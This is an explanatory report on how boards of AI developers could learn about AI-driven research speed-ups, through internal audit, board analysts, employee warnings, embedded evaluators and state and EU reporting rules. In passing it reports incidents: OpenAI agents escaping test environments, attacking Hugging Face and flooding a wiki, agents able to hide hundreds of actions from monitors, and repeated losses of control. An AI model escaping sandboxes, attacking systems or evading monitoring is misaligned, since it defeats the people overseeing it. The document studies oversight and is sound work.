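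The board should also agree in advance what will happen if the measures reach certain values. No level of Anthropic's index triggers action, and the threshold in Anthropic's policy applies to a quantity that the index does not measure. Directors could, for example, require executives to call them within a week if the best estimate of AI's contribution passed 1.5, or if agents began to finish week-long tasks without help. Choosing the numbers before anybody knows whether the next model will exceed them is more important than the exact numbers chosen.

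### Companies that founders control

Good figures would be less useful to directors at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, because founders control most of the shareholder votes there. If Meta's directors learned that an internal model was speeding up research dangerously and dismissed Mark Zuckerberg for hiding it, he could use his votes to replace them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin could do the same at Alphabet if they voted together, and so could Elon Musk at SpaceX. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) likens Anthropic's arrangements to theirs, but Anthropic's founders cannot use their special share to elect or remove the directors whom the Trust chooses. Directors at a founder-controlled company can still question the founder, refuse to approve a plan, or resign and explain why. A founder who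 values their advice or fears the publicity may listen, but the directors cannot force him to.

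## Internal audit, board staff and employees who write to directors

A board that asks for quarterly figures on research speed needs somebody to check them. At many large companies, internal auditors do this kind of work. They are employees, but they report to the board rather than to the executives whose work they examine. Directors could also hire their own analysts, or rely on employees who approach them directly, as OpenAI's outside directors did in 2023.

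### Why internal auditors report to the board

The three-lines model divides responsibility for a company's risks among three groups. At an AI developer, the researchers who train and test a model would be responsible for its risks. Risk managers, such as a safety or security team, would help the researchers and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors would check whether both groups were doing their jobs properly, and would take no part in the work themselves. As Schuett notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), most listed companies use the three-lines model, and it is especially popular in finance.

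Risk managers usually answer to an executive, who can soften their findings before the directors see them. Internal auditors answer to the board, normally through its audit committee, so no executive should be able to keep a finding from the directors. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the directors how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that estimate, which may rest on a flawed method.

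In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research vice president whose role was expanded to cover both research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. That is an advantage, because a safety team that first sees a model just before launch can change very little. But one executive is now responsible for much of the research and for the checks on it, which makes auditors outside her department more useful to the board.

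### Schuett's case for auditing AI developers

Schuett argues that a developer's tests for dangerous abilities can mislead its board, and that auditors could catch the problems. Staff may not have run an important test. The people who built a model may also interpret its test results, and they have a strong incentive to release it. Auditors could challenge those interpretations. They could also attend meetings and interview staff to check whether the company follows the intent of its safety policy or only meets its formal requirements.

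Some of this work needs little knowledge of AI. OpenAI's monitoring software did not run on the evaluations in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. An auditor could have found that gap in June 2026 by comparing a list of current evaluations with the software's records.

He also thinks employees who fear retaliation could trust auditors, who work inside the company but not for its executives, so a worried engineer would not have to take secrets outside. He cites the dismissal of Sam Altman as an example of how much can depend on what executives tell a board, though he finds it difficult to say what an audit team would have changed. An audit team would probably have helped with the disputed GPT-4 approvals, because auditors routinely check claimed approvals against the record, but it would have done nothing about the hundreds of employees who threatened to leave.

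Schuett concedes that researchers may find auditors annoying and bureaucratic, and that finding a serious flaw in a risk assessment could delay a release by weeks or months. Executives also influence auditors informally. A chief executive who cannot dismiss the head of audit can still suggest that this year's audit look at travel expenses. The quality of an audit also depends on the auditor, and very few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett recommends hiring some people from each field and training them in the other.

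He cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud. These studies are weak evidence that an audit team would improve an AI developer, because they come from other industries and well-run companies may be more willing to pay for good auditors.

### Whether any AI developer has such a team

In a version of the paper updated in 2024, Schuett wrote that no frontier AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function, although he had only public information. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance as a whole or their compliance with their own safety policies. OpenAI has shown no public sign of setting up an audit team for AI capabilities since then. Alphabet and Meta, as large public companies, presumably have auditors for their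 accounts and financial controls, but that does not mean anybody audits their claims about unreleased models.

Anthropic has a team assigned to show how its safety methods could fail. The team does some of the testing that an auditor would want, but there is no public evidence that it reports to the board. Anthropic may soon need a conventional internal audit function, because the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have one within a year of their initial public offering. Unless the directors ask for more, the auditors would probably spend most of their time on financial controls.

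### How a developer could set one up

Gomez and colleagues compare several audit designs, partly to help companies follow the European Union's code of practice for AI. Auditors could examine the models, the computer systems around them, or the way people make decisions about them. Checking a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive and the results go out of date quickly. Checks on decision-making are cheap and stay valid for longer, but they can fail to reflect what happens in practice. For example, the credit-reporting company Equifax had written policies for handling security incidents, but it left a known weakness unrepaired, and hackers used it in 2017. Gomez and colleagues rate a combination of all three kinds of audit as the most resilient, though the most expensive.

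An audit of decision-making could check what reaches the directors. The auditor would pick twenty important test results from the laboratory's records and follow each one upward, noting who received it, who shortened it and whether it appeared in the board papers. If four reached the directors, she could ask who decided to leave out the other sixteen and why.

Under professional standards, internal auditors should be able to see whatever they need. At an AI developer this includes some dangerous material, above all model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A thief who obtained them could run a copy of the model. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors monitored access for a limited time, or letting them work in a secure room. They warn that auditors who see only policies and procedures can judge whether a safeguard is well designed, but not whether it works. For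 that, auditors need interviews, incident records and technical logs. If the company refuses access, auditors should tell the board that their conclusions are limited.

Gomez and colleagues lean towards having the company employ a chief auditor who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. The chief auditor can keep the most sensitive material inside the company, and the specialists add skills and credibility. A fully external team would have to receive more secrets, and though it might seem more independent, it would have a conflict of interest if its firm also sold the company advice.

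They also recommend different schedules for different subjects. Annual audits are standard, but major AI models have been coming out about every 110 days, so three could appear between audits. Annual checks might be enough for the rules on who makes decisions, while automated checks could run continuously on the computer systems. When something unexpected happens, auditors can do a rapid review in six to eight weeks. Even a rapid review would probably have been too slow for the Hugging Face attack. If it had begun on 26 May, about when OpenAI staff noticed agents on the internet, it would have finished between 7 and 21 July. The agents left their test environment again on 8 July.

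### Auditing a claim that AI speeds research by 20 percent

Suppose an AI developer's board paper contains the sentence "AI speeds our research by 20 percent", and the directors ask the internal auditor whether it is true. The auditor should first find out what the claim means. If research is 20 percent faster, a ten-week project takes about 8.3 weeks. If projects take 20 percent less time, it takes eight. The difference is small at 20 percent, but at 80 percent research would be 1.8 times as fast on the first reading and five times as fast on the second.

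She then needs several kinds of evidence, because each can fail.

| Evidence | What she does with it | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The survey or spreadsheet behind the figure | Recalculates the 20 percent and sees which teams it left out | The executive guessed, so there is nothing to recalculate |
| Computing logs | Looks for work that is missing from the list of research projects | Staff and agents share accounts, or someone has deleted old logs |
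| A sample of finished projects | Compares how long they took with similar projects from before | The older projects were easier, or slow projects are still unfinished |
| Private interviews with researchers | Asks which steps AI did and how long those steps used to take | Researchers misjudge the time saved, or are afraid to contradict a manager |
| A trial of similar tasks with and without AI | Measures the time saved directly | Short tasks may be a poor guide to whole projects |

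Interviews are weaker evidence than they seem, because people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, sixteen experienced programmers estimated that AI tools had cut their working time by about 20 percent, but the tools had increased it by 19 percent. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the trial is now better evidence about people's estimates than about the tools.

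The auditor may not be able to tell from the sample of projects how much of a speedup came from AI. Suppose comparable projects used to take ten weeks and now take seven, which makes them 43 percent faster, but the company has also bought more chips. If the new chips alone would have cut the time to 8.4 weeks, AI has made research 20 percent faster (8.4/7 = 1.2), as the executive claimed. If the chips made no difference, AI has made it 43 percent faster. The auditor should report the range and explain which assumption produces the executive's figure.

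An average can also be correct and still leave out what directors most need to know. Suppose a company finished 100 projects last quarter, each of which would have taken ten weeks without AI. Ninety teams used the public model and took nine weeks each. Ten teams had an unreleased prototype and took two and a half weeks each. Together they needed 835 weeks instead of 1,000, so research was about 20 percent faster. An executive who reported only that figure would be telling the truth, but the directors would not learn that the teams with the prototype were working four times as fast as they would without AI, or that the other teams may get the prototype next month.

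If the auditor picked 20 of the 100 projects at random, she would have about a one in ten chance of missing the prototype completely. So she should take a separate sample for each model, which requires a complete list of models in use. She can check the executives' list against the computing logs. If research used 10 million chip-hours and the listed projects account for 9.4 million, she has to find out what used the other 600,000.

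The auditor might tell the directors that 20 percent is a fair average, and that teams with the prototype are about four times as fast. Auditors usually let the people they have audited check a draft for mistakes. An executive could use this check to press her to move the fourfold figure to an appendix. She could refuse more easily if the board alone could dismiss her or set her pay.

### Directors with their own analysts

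The law professors Gilson and Gordon have proposed Board 3.0 as a remedy for part-time directors' dependence on management. Their Board 1.0 was the mid-twentieth-century board of advisers to the chief executive, and Board 2.0 is today's board of part-time independent monitors. Under Board 3.0, a company would add a few directors who spend much more time on the job, receive much of their pay in long-term shares and have a staff of analysts to study the business. They modeled it on private equity firms, whose appointees to a company's board can use the firm's staff to examine the company in detail.

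An auditor can tell directors whether the 20 percent figure is accurate. Analysts could work on questions that management has not raised, such as what would happen to the company's safety measures if all 100 teams got the prototype. In terms of Adams and Ferreira's model, the analysts would make it less likely that only the chief executive knew which decisions deserved the board's attention. Even Christiano, an AI researcher, could benefit from an analyst with a month to spend on one measurement.

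The most serious objection is that the analysts would still get their data from management. Unless they had their own access to logs and staff, they could only read the board papers more carefully. Executives might also complain of a second management team that questions every decision without being responsible for the results, and they might share less with it. The other directors might defer to the two or three who are better informed, leaving them to do the whole board's work.

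Board 3.0 fits an AI developer badly in one respect, because Gilson and Gordon designed it to improve business performance. A director with a lot of shares might welcome the news that research was going four times as fast. An AI developer that wanted these directors to worry about safety would have to pay them in some other way. It would also need to stop analysts from moving straight into its well-paid research jobs, because analysts hoping for those jobs would be reluctant to annoy the people who could hire them.

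### A private line to the board

Employees can tell directors things that auditors and analysts may not think to look for. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risks anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks from AI are not yet regulated. Internal acceleration is one of these unregulated risks. California has since required large developers to provide some form of anonymous reporting channel.

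Anonymity is hard to guarantee when few people know about a system. If only twelve employees have used a prototype, an executive who hears of a complaint about it has twelve possible senders to consider. Directors will also often need to ask the sender further questions. A good channel would therefore run outside the company's systems, allow replies, and go to a director or auditor without passing through management.

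### Warnings about security at OpenAI

Employees at OpenAI have taken concerns to both executives and directors. The New York Times reported that the two who emailed top executives about poor monitoring of model tests, months before the Hugging Face attack, did not prompt any new security measures. Employees also asked about weaknesses in the software the company used to manage everyday safety, and said managers dismissed the questions or acted too slowly. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them. As far as is publicly known, the emails went no further than the executives. If the senders had copied in the Safety and Security Committee, its members could have asked about the monitoring before July.

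Other warnings did reach the board. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story based on five unnamed sources, describes staff who raised concerns with senior leaders and directors, in some cases before ChatGPT came out in 2022. They thought OpenAI's controls were so lax that foreign governments could obtain its technology fairly easily. For example, anyone with access to the main code repository could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls.

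In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo arguing that China could infiltrate the company. Later that year, after a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages, he shared the memo with some of the directors. He said in a 2024 podcast interview that the company gave him a formal warning for sharing it with them. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 but denied that his security concerns were the reason.

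The public record does not show what the directors did with any of these warnings. They may have pressed executives in private and received reassuring answers. Some of the staff who raised concerns concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Of the six directors, only D'Angelo kept his seat through November 2023, so the new directors may not have known about Aschenbrenner's memo. OpenAI appointed a new head of information security in October 2024, and in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. Nobody has reported that directors asked for either step. OpenAI's directors are known to have acted on material from inside the company only once, in response to a memo from Sutskever, a fellow director, about the chief executive's honesty.

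### The dismissals of 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

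OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of leaking information about the internal design of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on the app Signal. A week later the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

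OpenAI's research leaders said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They also said OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company has not published details of the violations, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says managers told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when Forlini asked. Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she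 reported it within minutes. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has good reason to guard its secrets. In October, federal agents arrested one of its engineers on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Disappearing messages make an investigation harder, but Korbak calls them a basic security practice, and Sutskever used a disappearing email to protect his memo from leaks. Still, even a clearly written policy can leave staff unsure of the rules. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it.

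In August, Balesni had written a proposal that AI companies should agree not to build models whose written reasoning people cannot read. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. No public evidence connects that conversation to his dismissal or shows what the board member did about the proposal. The researchers also mention a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, but they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised this accusation with them.

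On 8 October the three published their letter, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models' reasoning, to set clear rules on how staff may talk to outside safety groups, and to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They also asked for the letter to be circulated widely among employees.

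The company's research leaders answered publicly the next day. They agreed that the whole industry should commit to keeping models' reasoning readable, and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. The researchers had written to the committee that oversees OpenAI's management, but only management is known to have replied publicly. The committee's proceedings are confidential, so it may have responded privately or asked questions of its own.

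Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. If he is right, the directors are losing one of the few sources that executives do not control. That holds even if the dismissals were justified, because the remaining staff cannot see the evidence. The board's safety committee could read the investigation file, interview the three researchers and tell staff whether any of the three lost their job for raising a concern. OpenAI's wish to keep employment matters private is no reason to withhold the file from its own directors. Employees would have more reason to believe the committee than the managers who made the decision.

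## Outside evaluators and laws that require reporting

The safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 wanted the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators. An embedded evaluator has continuing access to a developer's systems and staff but works for another organisation, and so has less to lose than an employee by reporting bad news. Laws that make developers report to a government might also help directors, because executives then have to collect information that the board can ask to see.

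### METR's access to Anthropic

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

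Anthropic announced an agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can remove information in narrowly defined categories, and METR may object publicly without revealing what was removed.

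METR's staff may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (a model's internal design). The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic told its employees to share other information with METR but considers architecture too likely to leak. Withholding architecture could matter for safety. Balesni's proposal at OpenAI concerned designs that let a model reason without writing its thoughts down. If Anthropic adopted such a design, METR might notice that the written reasoning had become shorter but be unable to find out why. Directors would have a legal right to that information, but few would know to ask for it.

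Anthropic chose both METR and its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Faculty directly. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, but Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR is in a stronger position because it would survive losing access to any one developer. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

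Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to do so. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison accurately describes where METR's staff sit, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank cannot send its inspectors away. US bank supervisors also address their examination reports to the bank's board, and no such rule is known to apply at Anthropic.

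### What METR learned about research speed

METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier came from a separate investigation that began before the embedded arrangement. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined data on training and computing power, saw test scores of unreleased models and interviewed staff. It found that progress on Anthropic's own capability index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

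Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

METR also thought that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though it considered that figure very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18. On these figures, AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18). If a board had told its executives to call when the estimated speedup from AI passed 1.5, METR's figures would have been a reason to call.

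Much more dramatic internal evidence came from informal polls on the company's Slack, where employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally.

Outside reviewers can also find faults in the company's reasoning. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of their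 questions. A director who read only the February report would have had its conclusion for over two months without knowing about this weakness.

The next risk report, in August, covered events only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now looked long. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes two more internal models that finished training between August and October, too late for that report.

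Anthropic's redactions force readers outside the company to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as saying that the removed details explain exactly what is driving the speed-up, so they are probably the details the board most needs.

### OpenAI's pilot and its four assessors

OpenAI's first trial of embedded evaluation ran from 21 July 2026, the day it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the software that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and kept its laptops in the building.

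The external evaluators found, among other things, that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings and the public got a broad summary. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share, and under the terms of the pilot the evaluators could not independently disclose what was redacted. The evaluators said they expected more openness next time.

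METR had more freedom to describe redactions in its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. However, the investigators had planned to spend only two days at OpenAI. They stayed for six, over three visits, after noticing gaps in the data, and received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit. If they had left after two days, they might have believed they had seen everything.

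On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed the scope of each assignment in advance. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a broader survey. Transluce will assess the tests OpenAI uses to check whether its models behave as intended.

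OpenAI said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, but the terms give them much less freedom than an employee has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that none of the assessors can read the company's Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, whom OpenAI must approve beforehand. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

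This rule would discourage the people most worth hearing from, such as an engineer who thinks managers are hiding a problem and will not want an outsider to tell the company that she called. Even if she talks, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

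OpenAI's caution is understandable because one employee's offhand remark can be wrong and evaluators can be a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, though it believed they obtained nothing sensitive. OpenAI says there are no agreed standards yet, assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and it expects its relationships with them to deepen. Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, thinks the company is quietly abandoning Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Korbak is right that, on the published terms, OpenAI has not yet delivered the access Altman described.

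The assessors are also unlikely to tell anyone how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research, because they were assigned to examine whether models misbehave and whether safeguards would catch it. Mowshowitz adds that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

### Who receives the findings

Published accounts of these agreements describe what evaluators may tell the public, but mention no right to report to directors. OpenAI has said that its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work on the inner workings of models. Transluce may not publish its results on models that exist only inside OpenAI. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could ask for those results, and its members would be among the few people able to question executives about them.

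Evaluators may also soften their reports to keep their access. METR and Redwood stood by their Hugging Face findings, but said their decisions about drafting and redaction were influenced by the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the result of an earlier pilot with four companies, that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them. A reader commenting on that report pointed to a footnote acknowledging that companies could leave the process without any announcement. METR deserves credit for disclosing these pressures, but directors should not treat a mild report as proof that a problem is small.

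Financial auditors used to face a similar conflict, because the managers whose accounts they checked often controlled their contracts. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committee of a US-listed company has hired the outside auditor, set its fee and received its reports. A developer's safety committee could do the same with an evaluator. It could also agree on the scope of the evaluation, receive the unredacted report on the same day as the executives, and meet the evaluators without executives present.

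The committee would still need technical help to choose a sensible scope, and the evaluators would still depend on staff for data. But an executive who disliked the findings could no longer end the contract, and the evaluators would have less reason to please management.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the law most likely to bring an employee's warning to an AI developer's directors. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to provide an internal channel where employees can anonymously report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The company must update the employee monthly and share complaints and its responses to them with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If a complaint accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing,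 the company does not have to share it with that person.

If this channel had existed at OpenAI in 2023, Sutskever's sources might have been able to reach the board without Altman reading their complaint. However, the law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who just uses a fast new model may not qualify. Even if she does, faster research is neither a violation nor a specific danger, so she would have to explain what harm she expected it to cause.

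Quarterly reporting can also be slow. Suppose a member of OpenAI's on-call staff had complained about the agents' message board on 27 June 2026, just after the company had sent its second-quarter batch to directors. The company could have waited until the end of September to share the complaint, more than two months after the agents attacked Hugging Face.

SB 53 separately requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident involving dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading its developer's control. The law does not require developers to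 report a figure for research speed, or executives to give the board a copy of the summary.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. However, deception that evades the developer's monitoring can count without injury if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's executives could plausibly have concluded that most of the company's escaped agents did not meet this definition.

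New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers were still preparing for it in December 2026. The state amended the act in early 2026 to follow California's law more closely, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is shorter than California's. It also created an office in the Department of Financial Services to supervise developers. The shorter deadline might indirectly help directors learn about incidents, because if executives have three days to decide whether to tell a regulator, a sensible general counsel will want the board to know as well.

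Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits. An auditor could compare the executives' claims with logs and test results, as an internal auditor would, and so give directors evidence that a company's own summary cannot. How much this would help directors depends on what the auditor examines and who reads the results. If the auditor checks only whether the company follows its safety policy, and the policy contains no measure of research speed, the board would learn nothing about internal acceleration from even a perfect audit.

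### The European code and the White House accord

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers boards most extensively. The code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code.

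Under the code, a developer assigns responsibility for overseeing its most serious risks to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. The developer also assigns someone, such as the head of internal audit, to assure that committee or body that the company's risk assessments and safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's safety and risk committee both fit the oversight role, but it is much less clear who provides the assurance at either company.

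The assurance role would serve directors better than any of the state reports, because whoever holds it would tell the board whether to believe the executives. But the code doesn't say when or how often this person must report to the board, and it lets companies adapt the role to their own structure. A developer could technically comply with an annual presentation on its procedures, like the ones AmSouth's compliance officer gave its directors.

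Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models by the time it goes on the market, and update it at least every six months if the model is among their most capable. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider, so it comes closest of these texts to covering internal acceleration, though a model's ability to do research is different from how much it actually speeds up the company's work. A prototype that the company never sells may not need a report.

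The code's rules on incidents also have gaps. OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the incident fitted neither of the code's main categories, security breaches and serious harm. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks without announcing it. If no rule required them to tell the AI Office, no regulatory filing would have alerted the directors either.

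Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its measures include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is one page long, has no legal force and does not specify how the outside reviews should work. OpenAI says its four assessors support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety, so the accord will change little at either company unless the auditor reports to the committee.

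| Rule | What someone must report | Who reports it | Who receives it | How often | Does it cover internal acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: complaints | Staff warnings about catastrophic risk or violations, with the company's responses | The developer | Officers and directors, except anyone accused | At least quarterly | Only if a complaint links it to a danger or violation |
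| California's SB 53: internal use | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The developer | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Only as a cause of catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | The developer | Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours | No |
| European code: model reports | Serious risks from a model, and safeguards against them | The developer | AI Office | At release, then at least every six months for the most capable models | Partly, through a model's ability to automate research |
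| European code: assurance | Whether the company's risk management is adequate | Internal audit or outside reviewers | A board committee or similar independent body | No fixed interval | Only if the reviewer includes it |
| White House accord | An outside review of safety controls | An external auditor | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### What directors gain from a regulator's demand

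Supporters of reporting laws can argue that a regulator's demand solves one of a director's main difficulties, because executives cannot tell directors they have no figures if the law makes them produce some. A recent California case gives this argument some support. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, in October 2026 and sued the company on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported that, according to his complaint, OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing.

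It is not public whether OpenAI compiled that number because of the subpoena or whether its safety committee already had it. With that number, a director can now ask for the date of each case, which model was involved, and when executives first told the committee. The cases also count as a warning, which directors would be unwise to ignore given their oversight duty.

The lawsuit is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on Bonta's claims that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition and created a public nuisance. OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the state was singling out the company over a problem every major AI developer has identified.

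Executives still write the reports. Bonta alleges that nobody knows the true extent of OpenAI's violations because the company has not been open about them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also had to decide what counted as losing control. If its staff treat an agent's unexpected internet access as an ordinary nuisance, they may never count it.

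An executive can also satisfy a vague rule without revealing much. Suppose AI has made a company's research 1.6 times as fast. The company's quarterly summary to California could read, "We assessed catastrophic risk from internal use and found it to be low." The executives might honestly believe this, but a director who obtained the summary would learn nothing about the speed-up. Anthropic's February report contained far more detail, and METR still found its conclusion inadequately supported. METR could make that judgement only because it had seen more than the report.

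More precise reporting rules would help if lawmakers chose the right figure. OpenAI has called for a requirement that AI companies publicly disclose their progress towards AI that improves itself, and has begun to release its own data. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work. If an agent's workday is worth a tenth of a person's, the agents add 31 percent to the team's output. If it is worth as much as a person's, they raise output to just over four times what the people would produce alone. If a law required companies to report only the 3.1 figure, directors could not tell from it how much the agents add.

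Reporting laws may still be useful to directors. Executives who mislead a board risk their jobs, but if they also mislead a state, they may expose the company to fines. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so lawyers have a reason to check the wording and keep the evidence behind it. A million dollars is very little to OpenAI or Anthropic, but an investigation would be much more unpleasant.

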